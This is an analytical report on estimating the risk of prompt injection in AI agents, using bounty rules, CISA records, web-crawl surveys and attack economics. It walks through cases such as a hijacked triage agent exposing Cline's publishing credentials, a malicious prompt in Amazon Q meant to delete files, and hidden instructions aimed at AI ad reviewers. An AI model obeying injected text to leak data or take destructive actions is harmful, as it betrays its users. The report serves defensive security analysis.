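Replaying conversations is a weak way to estimate the risk of prompt injection. The main study left out business accounts, coding agents and any conversation with a file attached, which cover many of the settings where agents process outside content. Ordinary traffic also contains few attacks to replay. According to OpenAI, the method cannot be expected to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

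### Low yields that still paid

Spam shows that attackers can make money from success rates that would look negligible in a test. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated a botnet, a network of hijacked computers used to send spam, and tracked its messages to measure the "conversion rate", the probability that a spam email leads to a sale.

Altospam, a company that sells email filtering, reports that the campaign advertising a sham pharmacy sent about 350 million messages over 26 days and led to 28 purchases, or one for every 12.5 million messages. The purchases would have brought in about €2,230. Buytaert reports in a blog post also called *Spamalytics* that the researchers estimated large spam networks' revenue at more than $3.5 million a year. This estimate is rough because it scales up from just 28 purchases, and it covers revenue, not profit.

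Spam's rate of one in 12.5 million is hard to compare directly with an agent's attack success rate of 0.2%, because spam's rate counts every message sent, including those that filters stopped, while the agent's rate counts only content that the model read. Even so, the agent's rate is about 25,000 times as high, so filters would have to stop all but about one in 25,000 malicious emails for the two rates to match.

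What an attacker earns also depends on the value of each success and the cost of each message:

Expected profit = messages × (success rate × value of a success − cost per message)

The pharmacy's purchases were worth about €80 each, so an average message earned less than a thousandth of a cent. Spam could be profitable only because hijacked computers made sending it almost free. An injected email costs no more to send, but the attacker then has to turn the stolen data into money. A customer's card details may be easy to sell, but Ana's flour invoice isn't, and a thief who collected ten thousand like it might earn nothing. The spam precedent shows that a low success rate doesn't protect anyone by itself, but it doesn't show that every injection with a low success rate would be profitable.

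### What keeps the total down

Several things can keep a campaign below the total that the first equation predicts. Delivery filters act first. If a filter stops 90% of 10,000 malicious emails, 1,000 exposures remain. At a success rate of 0.1%, the expected number of compromises then falls from ten to one, assuming the emails that get through are no more persuasive than the rest.

Simple filters would catch many of the injected instructions on the web today. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) found 15,387 injected instructions in web pages and server responses, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. Attackers could avoid such filters by writing new instructions, so the gain might not last.

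A vendor can respond to an attack only after somebody notices it. If one victim in fifty notices and reports the theft, the first report will arrive, on average, with the fiftieth theft. At a success rate of 0.1%, that takes about 50,000 exposures. If the attack is concealed, a smaller share of victims will report it and the first report will take longer to arrive. Failed attempts can also expose an attacker, and Anthropic cites the growing chance of detection as one reason real attackers have a harder task than its testers.

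The harm also depends on how quickly the vendor acts once it knows about the vulnerability. Suppose the emails arrive evenly over ten days and the vendor changes the assistant on its own servers at the end of the second day. That would prevent eight of the ten expected compromises, with no action by customers. If customers had to install an update, some of the eight would still happen. Being able to deploy a repair quickly helps little until the repair is ready. Microsoft could repair EchoLeak on its own servers, but it took five months.

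Rate limits give a vendor time to detect an attack and fix the vulnerability. A vendor can restrict how much mail one sender delivers across all its customers, or how often assistants write to an address that none of them has used before. These limits cap the number of exposures or thefts that occur before a person investigates, though they don't change the success rate of a single email. They are particularly useful when one update has made every customer vulnerable.

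### Exposure is the least-known number

A low rating for a rare flaw is easiest to justify when agents hardly ever read the attacker's text. The best public evidence for this comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl of the public web and confirmed injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. The instructions were even rarer on the most popular sites.

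Most of the instructions posed little danger to users. Many were written to make a model produce nonsense, and others to stop AI systems from copying the page or to expose automated visitors. Across all their sources, Khodayari and colleagues found only 13 instructions meant to extract data, and nine of those targeted the model's own hidden instructions. Google's researchers reached a similar conclusion from their own search of the web. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes them as finding mostly individual site owners "who seemed to be running experiments or pranks".

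Models also seldom followed the injected instructions. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models pages containing 100 of the instructions and asked for summaries. Closed commercial models followed the injected instruction in five of 800 trials, or 0.6%. Small open models followed it in 4.2% of trials, and in 8% when they received the page as plain text without the formatting that showed the instruction was hidden.

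These figures allow a rough calculation for a hypothetical browsing agent. If we assume that its users' agents read one billion pages and that the pages resembled the crawl, about 8,000 would contain an injection. If the agents obeyed 0.6% of these injections, they would obey about 50. If attempts to extract data were as rare among those 50 as in the whole collection, and worked as often as other injections, the vendor could expect about one theft for every 24 billion pages. On that evidence, the vendor could reasonably give this flaw a low priority for repair.

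Each step could be wrong by a large factor. A crawler cannot log in, so it cannot reach private mail, shared company documents or customer support tickets, where many agents work. A site can show malicious text to AI agents and a harmless page to a crawler. The search relied on known English phrases, so it missed instructions in other languages or unfamiliar wording. Khodayari and colleagues therefore treat their count as a lower bound. Google's search had a similar gap because it left out social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

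The crawl also covers only one point in time, and the number of injections changes. Khodayari and colleagues cite Google's finding that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Pages can expose agents for a long time. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained an injection. A browser agent takes in more than the page its user requested, and Anthropic counts every embedded document, advertisement and script as another possible carrier.

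A low average does not rule out a targeted attack. Someone who wants merger documents from a law firm's mailbox will write to that firm, so its exposure has little to do with how many malicious pages exist. A total that counts every compromise equally also hides how much more harm a failed merger does than nine lost invoices. A vendor could accept the low estimate for its customers in general and still tell the few with valuable data to switch off outgoing mail.

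Exposure, or how often deployed agents read an attacker's text, is the least-known number in the calculation. Laboratories publish success rates to a hundredth of a percent, and vendors know how many customers they have, but no public source records exposure. Vendors could estimate it by checking a random sample of the content their agents read, though finding no injections in 100,000 items would still be consistent with a rate of nearly 30 per million. Until vendors publish such estimates, anyone who gives an expected number of victims should also state the number of exposures they assumed.

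## Checking a rating against known exploitation

A team that repairs flaws in order of CVSS score treats the scores as forecasts of exploitation, which they are not. A rater can test that assumption by finding out which flaws attackers have used. Ana's vendor has a CVSS score of 5.3, an AIVSS score of 7.4 and an estimate of thefts based on a guessed number of malicious emails. None of these shows whether anybody has sent such an email to a real customer.

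Evidence about attacks comes in three strengths. A researcher demonstration is an attack on a test system or the researcher's own account. An attempt in the wild targets real users or systems, but nobody has confirmed that it worked. Confirmed harm means a victim, vendor or investigator has established a loss, such as stolen files. EchoLeak counts only as a demonstration despite its critical score, because Microsoft said it affected no customers.

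To test a score, a rater looks for the strongest evidence that attackers have used the flaw, then considers whether an attack would have left any evidence. The result should change the order of repairs more than the severity rating. In CVSS 4.0, the default value of the Exploit Maturity metric assumes that attacks are happening, so confirming one doesn't raise the score, though finding none can lower it.

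### Agent software in the KEV catalogue

At least seven entries in the KEV catalogue are vulnerabilities in software for building agents or connecting them to models. Langflow and n8n are tools for building agents and automated workflows, and LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests to models.

| Product | CVE | Added to KEV | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | CVE-2025-3248 | May 2025 | No login check |
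| n8n | CVE-2025-68613 | March 2026 | A workflow can run an attacker's code |
| Langflow | CVE-2026-33017 | March 2026 | A public address runs code without a login |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-42271 | June 2026 | Command injection |
| Langflow | CVE-2026-55255 | 2026 | One user can run another user's workflow |
| Langflow | CVE-2026-9198 | August 2026 | Code injection |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-59822 | September 2026 | Flaw in the gateway |

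At least six of the seven are ordinary code defects that an engineer could fix without changing a model. The other is in a gateway, so it is probably ordinary too. Callahan counts two more entries from the same September batch in *Three-of-Seven CISA KEV Additions Now Target AI Infrastructure*, one in the web framework Starlette and one in the software repository Artifactory. Many products without AI use both, so the table omits these entries.

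Attackers were using flaws that already had high scores. The 2025 Langflow flaw scored 9.8 (The Hacker News, *Critical Langflow Flaw Added to CISA KEV List Amid Ongoing Exploitation Evidence*), and the n8n flaw scored 10.0 (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in n8n to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*). The Langflow flaw that exposes other users' workflows scored 9.9 (Qualys, *CISA Warns About Langflow Authorization Bypass Vulnerability Exploitation (CVE-2026-55255)*), and the August code injection scored 9.8 (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws*). LiteLLM's command injection scored slightly lower, at 8.7 (Vulners, *LiteLLM Flaw CVE-2026-42271 Exploited in the Wild, Chains to Unauthenticated RCE*).

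The catalogue's entry rules make it hard for an agent hijacking to appear there. CISA has required a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. A flaw in a hosted assistant often has no identifier, and a vendor that has only made an attack rarer by retraining its model may have no clear remedy. A listing also doesn't prove harm, because CISA counts attempted as well as successful exploitation.

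The catalogue is also incomplete for ordinary software. BetaNews' *KEV catalog missing 88 percent of exploits* reports research by the security company Miggo on open-source software. An exploit can exist without anyone using it, so the share of attacked flaws missing from KEV may differ from 88%. Still, a rater shouldn't take a flaw's absence from KEV as proof that attackers haven't exploited it.

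### What CISA adds to prompt injection records

CISA also publishes SSVC answers alongside CVE records, including one on exploitation. Among 19 prompt injection records that the Common Weakness Enumeration lists under CWE-1427, published between February 2025 and November 2026, CISA recorded a public demonstration for six and no known exploitation for the other 13. It marked none as actively exploited.

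This is weaker evidence than it looks, because CISA answered within about eight days of publication in every case. It answered in less than 15 minutes for a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools with a CVSS score of 9.2. Unless CISA revisits a record, the answer shows only what people knew in the first few days.

The sample is also small. If attackers exploited prompt injection flaws at the 2% to 5% rate that Wixey cites for published CVEs in general, we would expect at most one exploited flaw among the 19, and the chance of seeing none would be 38% to 68%. The records therefore can't show that attackers avoid prompt injection.

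### Can an attacker automate a paragraph of text?

Under CISA's *Bod 26-04*, the SSVC answer on automation depends on whether an attacker can automate "all the steps necessary to exploit the vulnerability". CISA answered "no" for nine of the ten newest records, from August to November 2026, even though text seems easy to automate, since a script can send the same email to a million people. It answered "yes" for five of the nine older records under the same Common Weakness Enumeration entry.

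CISA doesn't seem to have changed its policy, and most of the difference between old and new records comes from the mix of flaws. In 12 of the 19 records, the attacker needs an account or needs someone else to act, and CISA answered "no" for 11 of those. The exception is an installer from Johnson Controls, which is probably in the wrong category because its flaw concerns where a program looks for its files. CISA answered "yes" for five of the other seven records, in which the attacker needs neither.

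Two records from November 2025 don't fit that explanation. Both describe code injection in Salesforce developer tools, and they have the same CVSS 3.1 metric values, the same score of 6.5 and the same SSVC technical impact rating of "total". CISA assessed them 17 hours apart and answered "no" for one and "yes" for the other. The records include no reason for the difference, and a rater should be wary of relying on this field alone.

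CISA's usual answer is easier to defend for some attacks than for others. CISA answered "no" for Vibe-Trading, a trading agent with a CVSS 4.0 score of 8.7, where an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or document but then has to wait for an agent to read it. It answered "yes" for nnU-Net, a medical imaging project where anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue and the project's agent would read it automatically. An attacker could copy the text just as easily in both cases, but could make the agent read it at will only in nnU-Net.

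Ana's flaw falls between the two. She has to ask for her summary, so CISA would probably answer "no". But a script could send the stranger's email to every address on a leaked customer list, and most of the assistants would have read it by the next morning. "Not automatable" would fairly describe an attack on one chosen person at a chosen moment, but it would be a poor guide to how many people a bulk campaign could reach.

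Whether a flaw is known to have been exploited can affect how quickly US federal agencies have to act. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* reports that a CISA directive issued on 10 June 2026 replaced two older mandates and ties each deadline to risk. The factors CISA lists are whether outsiders can reach the system, whether the flaw is in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, whether attackers can automate the attack and how much control they would gain, and they do not include the CVSS score.

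According to VPNCentral's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*, agencies may have to fix a flaw within three days, even if it isn't in KEV, when it is publicly exposed, attackers can automate its exploitation, and it gives them total control. CISA rated the technical impact of the Vibe-Trading flaw "total." If an agency ran that agent on a publicly exposed system, changing the answer for automation from "no" to "yes" could trigger the three-day deadline.

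### Why EPSS has little to work with

EPSS, which FIRST also publishes, bases its 30-day forecasts on past exploitation. Security companies detect much of this exploitation by recognising known patterns in network traffic, but a hijacked mail assistant may not produce such a pattern. The stranger's message looks like a delivery enquiry, and Ana's assistant sends the invoice through her normal mail service. EPSS also covers only flaws with CVE identifiers, so it can't give an estimate for many hosted agents.

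A rater needs many vulnerabilities to check EPSS estimates. Suppose EPSS gave each of the 29 vulnerabilities listed under CWE-1427 a 1% chance of being exploited in the next month. If the estimates were right and the vulnerabilities were independent, there would be a 75% chance that attackers exploited none of them that month. A month without exploitation would therefore be almost no evidence that 1% was too high.

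### Five cases on the same scale

Researchers demonstrated the nnU-Net flaw. An attacker could have used the text of a GitHub issue to make the project's agent post comments and change labels. The flaw scored 7.2, which is high, but CISA recorded only a demonstration and no attacks. The developers fixed it in version 2.4.1, and the record lists no victim.

An attack attempted in the wild in December 2025 targeted an AI advertisement checker. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a scam page selling "military" glasses. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* rates such attacks as high severity, but the team knows of no confirmed case in which one has fooled a deployed checker.

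In July 2025, an attacker used the public code repository of Amazon's coding assistant, the Amazon Q extension for Visual Studio Code, to get a malicious prompt into an official release. The prompt was meant to make the assistant delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon said that an error stopped the code from working and that no customer resources were affected. The flaw's record, CVE-2025-8217, describes the injected code as inert. This was an attempt on real users, but it exploited a weakness in how Amazon released its software and didn't require the assistant to read a stranger's message.

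The Langflow flaw CVE-2026-33017 led to confirmed harm. It was a critical flaw that let anyone run code on an exposed server without logging in. Particle.news' *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow RCE to KEV, Sets April 8 Deadline* cites researchers who saw attacks within about 20 hours of the advisory being published. The attackers stole files containing access keys. Nobody had published a working exploit when the attacks began, so a rater who saw "no known exploit" on the first day and decided to wait a week would have acted too late.

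A prompt injection probably contributed to harm involving Cline, a coding agent. On 17 February 2026, somebody used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, which installed another agent, OpenClaw, on developers' computers. The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours and was downloaded roughly 4,000 times. Eight days earlier, the researcher Adnan Khan had published *Clinejection*, which showed how an issue title on GitHub could hijack the agent that sorted Cline's incoming reports and expose the project's publishing credentials. Khan believes somebody else then used the same method to steal the credential.

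The Cline case is a reason for caution about the rating of the nnU-Net flaw, because two flaws with nearly the same entry point can need very different ratings. Both projects let an agent read issues written by strangers. CISA judged the technical impact on nnU-Net to be only partial, which may be right for an agent that can only relabel issues. But if the same automated system also has the credentials to publish a project's releases, an attacker who hijacks it can reach everyone who installs the software.

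### Searching the live web

Researchers can also search for injection attempts directly. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly web snapshots that each cover two to three billion pages. It first looked for common injection phrases, then used its Gemini model to classify each suspicious passage by its purpose and whether it belonged on the page, and people checked the results. The phrase search alone would have greatly overcounted attempts, because most of the matches were articles and research papers about prompt injection.

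Besides the pranks, Google found website owners who wanted AI summaries to include extra context, businesses that wanted assistants to recommend them over competitors, and sites that tried to drive AI visitors away. A few injections were meant to steal data, but they were crude. Google did not see significant numbers of the more advanced data-theft attacks that researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet used that research at scale.

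Google didn't publish the starting number behind the 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, so the figure is of limited use to a rater. The rise could have been from 100 pages to 132 or from 100,000 to 132,000. The figure is also nine months old, and Google expected attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents gained abilities and attackers automated their work.

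Unit 42, whose parent company sells protection against such attacks, drew a more alarming conclusion from its own observations, published in March 2026. It counted 22 techniques that attackers had used to construct injections and described the threat as "no longer merely theoretical". The evidence supports that description if "threat" refers to attempts. The examples include web pages with instructions for an agent to send $5,000 to the attacker's account, buy running shoes or delete a database, but they don't show that any agent followed the instructions.

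The two teams also disagree about crude but destructive instructions. Unit 42 has little information about which techniques succeed, so it rates attacks by the attacker's aim, and rates an order to delete a database as critical. Google found similar orders to delete files, but thought the example it examined was unlikely to work and was therefore more like the pranks. Both judgements are reasonable. Unit 42 is rating the damage if an agent obeys, and Google is also considering whether the agent will obey.

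Rating by intent also ranks some attacks oddly. Unit 42's scale rates getting a model to reveal its system prompt as critical, but an unauthorised payment as only high. VulnCheck gave the REMS flaw, which also exposed a system prompt, a score of 5.3, and Microsoft didn't accept a similar report about Copilot as a vulnerability. Most victims would surely rather have a system prompt leaked than lose $5,000. A rater should use Unit 42's labels to sort attacks by the attacker's aim, and assign severity separately.

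A third survey, by the security company Forcepoint, suggests that some injections may be more than individual experiments. Like Google, Forcepoint found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but it found the same injection templates on several websites. According to Help Net Security, Forcepoint's researchers took this as a sign of "organized tooling". It could equally mean that people copy injections from one another, as they do with other web code. Evidence that the sites shared an owner or sent money to the same account would help to settle which explanation is right.

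### OWASP's incidents and its vote

OWASP compared professional opinion with recorded incidents for the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of the main risks in products built on language models. The project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, according to ReversingLabs. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for automated classifiers to sort. The project based a quarter of the final ranking's weight on these data and the rest on a vote by practitioners.

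Prompt injection ranked first among OWASP's LLM risks for the third time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it wouldn't have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked the risks by incidents alone. For sensitive information disclosure, which ranked second, the vote closely matched the incidents.

OWASP explains the gap by saying that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may well be true, but the same explanation could fit any risk that people fear and rarely see. OWASP could test it by checking whether companies with weak defences suffer noticeably more successful injections than companies with strong ones.

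Some of the gap could also come from how analysts classify incidents. If a stranger's email makes an assistant leak an invoice, one analyst might record a prompt injection and another a disclosure of sensitive information. A third might record excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model too much power (it rose from sixth to third in the new list). All three would be describing Ana's theft, but only the first would add to the count for prompt injection.

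OWASP's "incidents" also include records from vulnerability databases, and many of those records describe flaws that nobody is known to have attacked. The total therefore mixes demonstrations, attempts and confirmed harm. Separate counts for each would be more useful for checking ratings. A high place on the list currently shows mainly what practitioners worry about, so a rater shouldn't use it to raise the score of a particular flaw.

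### How much silence is worth

A lack of reported attacks is good evidence that a flaw isn't being exploited only if somebody would have noticed and reported the attacks. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 20% chance that attackers are already using a flaw like Ana's, then searches and finds no reports. If people detect and report 90% of such campaigns, the chance falls to about 2%. If they detect and report 10%, it falls only to about 18%.

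For Ana the second figure is more realistic. Her summary looked normal, and the only trace she could find is a message in her sent folder. Her vendor can detect the theft more easily, because it can look for assistants that wrote to an address their owner had never used. But it couldn't do this search if it recorded only what its customers typed, and not what its agent read and did.

Even if logging works, defences and attackers' incentives could explain the lack of reported exploitation. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* points out that Claude Code requires approval for sensitive operations and runs commands in an isolated environment, so an injection that fools the model may still achieve nothing. Google suggests that attackers used to find injection difficult and hijacked systems unreliable. An attacker who can take over a Langflow server with one request has little reason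 to send many emails in the hope that an assistant obeys one.

Published cases have the opposite bias, because researchers favour famous products and striking outcomes, such as a calendar invitation that opened a victim's Zoom camera. Criminals may prefer a simple attack on an obscure billing agent, and neither they nor the victim will want to publicise it. Counting conference talks would therefore overstate the danger to Gemini and Copilot and miss attacks on lesser-known agents.

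### Whether high scores pointed to the right flaws

Among ordinary defects in agent software, those known to have been exploited tend to have high scores. The five KEV entries with scores quoted above all scored at least 8.7. This makes sense because a flaw that lets anyone run code on an exposed server without a login is both severe and easy to exploit. But the catalogue lists only exploited flaws, so we can't use it to determine how many others scored 9.8 and were never exploited.

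The pattern does not hold for prompt injection. At least seven CWE-1427 records, excluding the misfiled installer, have high or critical scores, and CISA marked none of them as exploited. EchoLeak scored 9.3 and has no known victims. The injection that probably led to harm at Cline worked through an agent that sorted issues, and an analyst who looked only at that job could easily have given the injection a modest rating.

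A company that runs both Langflow and a mail assistant like Ana's should therefore fix a Langflow flaw listed in KEV before the assistant's flaw, even if the two have the same score. In the meantime, it can switch off the assistant's permission to send mail, which takes a minute and can be done before anyone reports an attack.

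## How labs and vendors triage reports

The first person to rate a flaw like Ana's is usually a triage engineer at the vendor, who has a queue of other reports and a set of company rules to apply. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all publish such rules. Their exclusions are similar, but given the same report, one company might rate it critical and another might reject it.

### Microsoft

Microsoft rates AI flaws with a table instead of a formula. The table has two security categories. Inference manipulation covers attacks that change a model's response without changing the model, including prompt injection. Inferential information disclosure covers attacks that use a model's answers to work out secrets, such as its training data or another user's prompt. Microsoft introduced the scheme in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* with a third category for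 tampering with a model during training, but has since dropped that category.

The severity of a prompt injection depends on what the attacker achieves and whether the victim has to do anything.

| What the injection allows | What the victim has to do | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing another user's data, or acting with that user's privileges | Nothing ("zero click") | Critical |
| Stealing another user's data, or acting with that user's privileges | Something, such as one or more clicks | Important |
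| Influencing what the model writes | – | None given |

The flaw let a stranger take Ana's data, so it belongs in one of the top two rows of Microsoft's table. Her daily request for a summary might count as a user action, but Microsoft didn't count the victim's question to Copilot as one when it scored EchoLeak. By that precedent, the flaw would be critical. Under CVSS 4.0 it scores 5.3, which is medium. Much of the difference arises because CVSS, unlike Microsoft's table, distinguishes between stealing one invoice and stealing a whole mailbox.

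Microsoft's engineers also consider "the ease of exploitation", but the company doesn't explain how much this can change a rating or whether it includes reliability. Two engineers could therefore disagree about Ana's flaw in the same way two CVSS analysts could. Microsoft calls the table a guideline, so a finder who disputes the result has little basis for an appeal.

For information disclosure, severity depends on how confidential the data are. Reconstructing another user's confidential prompt is rated Important, and copying a highly confidential model is rated Critical. Extracting the system prompt no longer counts as a vulnerability, as it did in the original scheme. Problems with what a model writes, such as hate speech or election falsehoods, are classed as in scope (eligible for investigation) or out of scope and get no severity level.

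Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer versions of Copilot and pays between $250 and $30,000. Inference manipulation earns at most $8,000, compared with $12,000 for information disclosure and $30,000 for code injection. If a report qualifies for several awards, Microsoft pays the highest, so a finder whose injection steals data has a reason to report it as information disclosure. The flaw must be at least Moderate in severity and reproduce on the latest version. Microsoft doesn't normally pay for injections that affect only the attacker, attempts to leak the system prompt, or attacks that need extensive or unlikely user actions.

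EchoLeak affected a different product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft ran a bounty for that product with the same range of awards from 17 February to 18 March 2026, but only for participants in a live hacking event.

The quality of the evidence has also affected the payment. Microsoft's *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC* defines three levels of report. A low-quality report lets staff reproduce the flaw but has no reliable proof of concept (a demonstration they can run themselves). A medium-quality report has one that works "reliably within a reasonable period of time", and a high-quality report also correctly analyzes the cause. For a critical injection in Copilot, a high-quality report paid $6,000 more than a low-quality one. Reliability therefore had a clearer effect on the payment than on the severity rating.

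These levels apply only to reports from before 20 October 2026. Microsoft (2026) has replaced them across its bounty programmes with a single judgement of each report as "Complete" or "Not Complete".

### Google

Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program, launched in October 2025, sets rewards by the outcome of an attack and the importance of the product (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*). Flagship products include Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications. *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* (McDade, 2025) lists Gmail, Drive, Meet and Calendar among those applications. The standard tier includes AI Studio and the coding agent Jules, and a third tier covers most other AI features.

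| Outcome | Flagship | Standard | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a victim's account or data | $20,000 | $15,000 | – |
| Stealing sensitive data | $15,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |

These are the highest base rewards that SecurityWeek reports. Bonuses for quality and novelty can raise a payment to $30,000, according to Particle News' *Google launches dedicated AI bug bounty with rewards up to $30,000*. Google pays up to $5,000 for a report of an attack that enables phishing, steals a model or manipulates an agent's stored context.

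SecurityWeek also reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment failures are out of scope, which taken literally would exclude Ana's flaw. But the explanation it quotes from Google concerns "content-related issues", and Particle News lists an indirect injection that unlocks a smart lock through Google Home as a qualifying attack. The two reports are consistent if Google bases rewards on the harm an attack causes, whatever the method. Google would then pay nothing for an injection that makes Gemini write something rude, but could pay the top reward for one that opens a front door. If Ana's assistant were part of Gmail, the theft of her flour invoice could in principle earn up to $15,000, provided Google considered the invoice sensitive.

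Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI products before the new programme, treated likelihood more explicitly by setting rewards with a grid of impact against probability. An attack rated high on both could earn $13,337, and one rated low on both earned only a public credit. Impact included the number of users at risk, which CVSS leaves out. Probability depended on what the attacker needed beforehand and whether the victim was likely to notice. Google didn't list the attack's success rate among these factors, so Ana's one in fifty had no obvious place in the grid.

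### OpenAI and the 50% rule

OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for problems that could cause real harm even if they don't meet its definition of a security vulnerability. It runs alongside its existing Security Bug Bounty. One category covers third-party prompt injection, in which an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. The agents covered include OpenAI's browser and ChatGPT Agent. The behaviour "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time".

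Two other categories concern agents. The first covers an agent that performs a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website at scale. The second covers any other harmful action by an agent, but the finder must show "plausible and material harm". Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI sometimes runs private bounties for certain kinds, such as those that could produce dangerous biological information. The announcement includes no severity levels or reward amounts.

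The 50% rule makes triage much easier. If an attack works half the time, an engineer who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. The chance is 41% for an attack that works 10% of the time, and about 10% for Ana's attack. Without a threshold, staff might have to run every doubtful report hundreds of times before they could reject it. The rule also helps them screen out reports based on a single lucky result.

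OpenAI's 50% threshold is imprecise because the announcement doesn't give the number of trials. In ten trials, an attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% has a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times and so failing the test. One with a true rate of 30% has a 15% chance of passing. OpenAI also doesn't define an attempt. If a single email works 10% of the time and attempts are independent, at least one email in a batch of ten works 65% of the time, so the same flaw fails or passes depending on whether the engineer counts each email or each batch as an attempt.

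An attack that passes the test also may not work on other customers, since it may depend on a setting in the finder's account. The rule tests whether staff can reproduce an attack, which is only loosely related to how many people the attack could hurt.

The greater concern is what falls below the line. Suppose a flaw works 10% of the time, and customers' agents read the attacker's text a million times:

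1,000,000 exposures × 0.10 = 100,000 expected compromises

The million is an assumption, and filters or a quick repair could prevent most of those compromises. Even so, an ineligible flaw could do far more damage than an eligible one that reaches a thousand people. The rule also applies the same threshold to a leaked calendar entry and a bank transfer, although an attack on bank accounts that works one time in ten is still a serious threat to customers.

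A vendor may still work on a flaw that doesn't qualify for its bounty. Bounty rules determine what the company will pay outsiders to find, and its own staff may work on much rarer failures. In testing GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI counted indirect attacks that succeeded about 2.9% of the time on average, well below the rate it requires from outside finders. OpenAI may also move a report to its security programme, and it considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy. Vendors exclude some flaws because a repair is already under way. Microsoft, for example, doesn't usually pay for types of flaw for which it is investigating a broad mitigation.

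OpenAI's threshold is therefore a reasonable way to ration staff time and bounty money. It would be a bad rule for rating severity. A customer who hears that OpenAI declined a report under this threshold learns only that the attack probably works less than half the time.

### Anthropic

Anthropic runs its bounty through HackerOne, which manages such programmes for other firms. In its policy, dated 7 May 2026, Anthropic asks for reproducible steps and a working proof of concept. It may close theoretical or false reports written by AI as "Not Applicable". It doesn't set a minimum success rate.

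The programme covers "infrastructure and code". Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations are out of scope, though finders can report them by email. The policy doesn't mention prompt injection by name, so it is unclear whether a flaw like Ana's qualifies. A finder who described it as a model following the wrong person's instructions might be told that it was out of scope because it concerned the model's responses. Showing that the product let a stranger's text trigger an outgoing email would make a better case.

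Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode that lets it edit files without asking, and other software on the computer may then run those files. Anthropic holds the user who turned on that mode responsible and doesn't consider the behaviour a vulnerability. Microsoft takes a similar position on trusted folders in its dispute with Tenable. Anthropic is also working on a general fix for attacks that bypass Claude Code's request for permission to run a command. It still accepts reports of these attacks, but will probably close them as duplicates if the fix covers them.

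Anthropic distinguishes core from non-core products, and treats anything released as a beta or research preview as non-core for its first month. New agents are often released this way, so someone who finds a flaw may have a reason to wait a month before reporting it, even though customers need it reported promptly.

Jailbreaks can earn much more under separate bounty programs. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of a system meant to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants tested the system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model.

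### The four sets of rules compared

| | What counts | Evidence | How the company sets severity or reward | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Theft of another user's data, or actions in their name | Reproduces on the latest version | Outcome, the victim's part, and ease of exploitation | Harm to the attacker alone; leaked system prompts |
| Google | Harm to a victim's account or data, and some other outcomes | A verifiable attack | Outcome and product tier, plus bonuses | Jailbreaks and other content problems |
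| OpenAI (safety programme) | A hijacked agent that leaks data or does harm | Works at least 50% of the time, for third-party injection | No public scale | Jailbreaks; content bypasses without demonstrable harm |
| Anthropic | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Reproducible steps and a working demonstration | Core or non-core product; no public severity table | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations |

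All four companies require a victim or some other demonstrable harm, and they send ordinary jailbreaks elsewhere. They disagree most about unreliable attacks. Ana's flaw could be rated critical at Microsoft and earn a five-figure sum at Google, but it would fall well short of OpenAI's threshold. Anthropic's decision would depend on whether the triage engineer attributed the flaw to the model or the product.

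These ratings are not interchangeable. A Microsoft "Critical" means an attacker can steal from a user who takes no action, while a large Google reward means the outcome was serious and the product was important. A customer comparing two agents would learn more from the outcome described in each report than from either company's label.

### What 264 vendors put in their policies

Most companies that sell AI products offer finders much less than these four do. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) identified 264 vendors from lists of AI products compiled by the market research firm Gartner. They then searched company websites, bounty platforms and the standard file in which a website can publish its security contact, and collected 168 policies.

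Of the vendors studied, 40% ran a paid bounty programme, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 8% offered only a contact address. The other 36% had no public way to report a flaw. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

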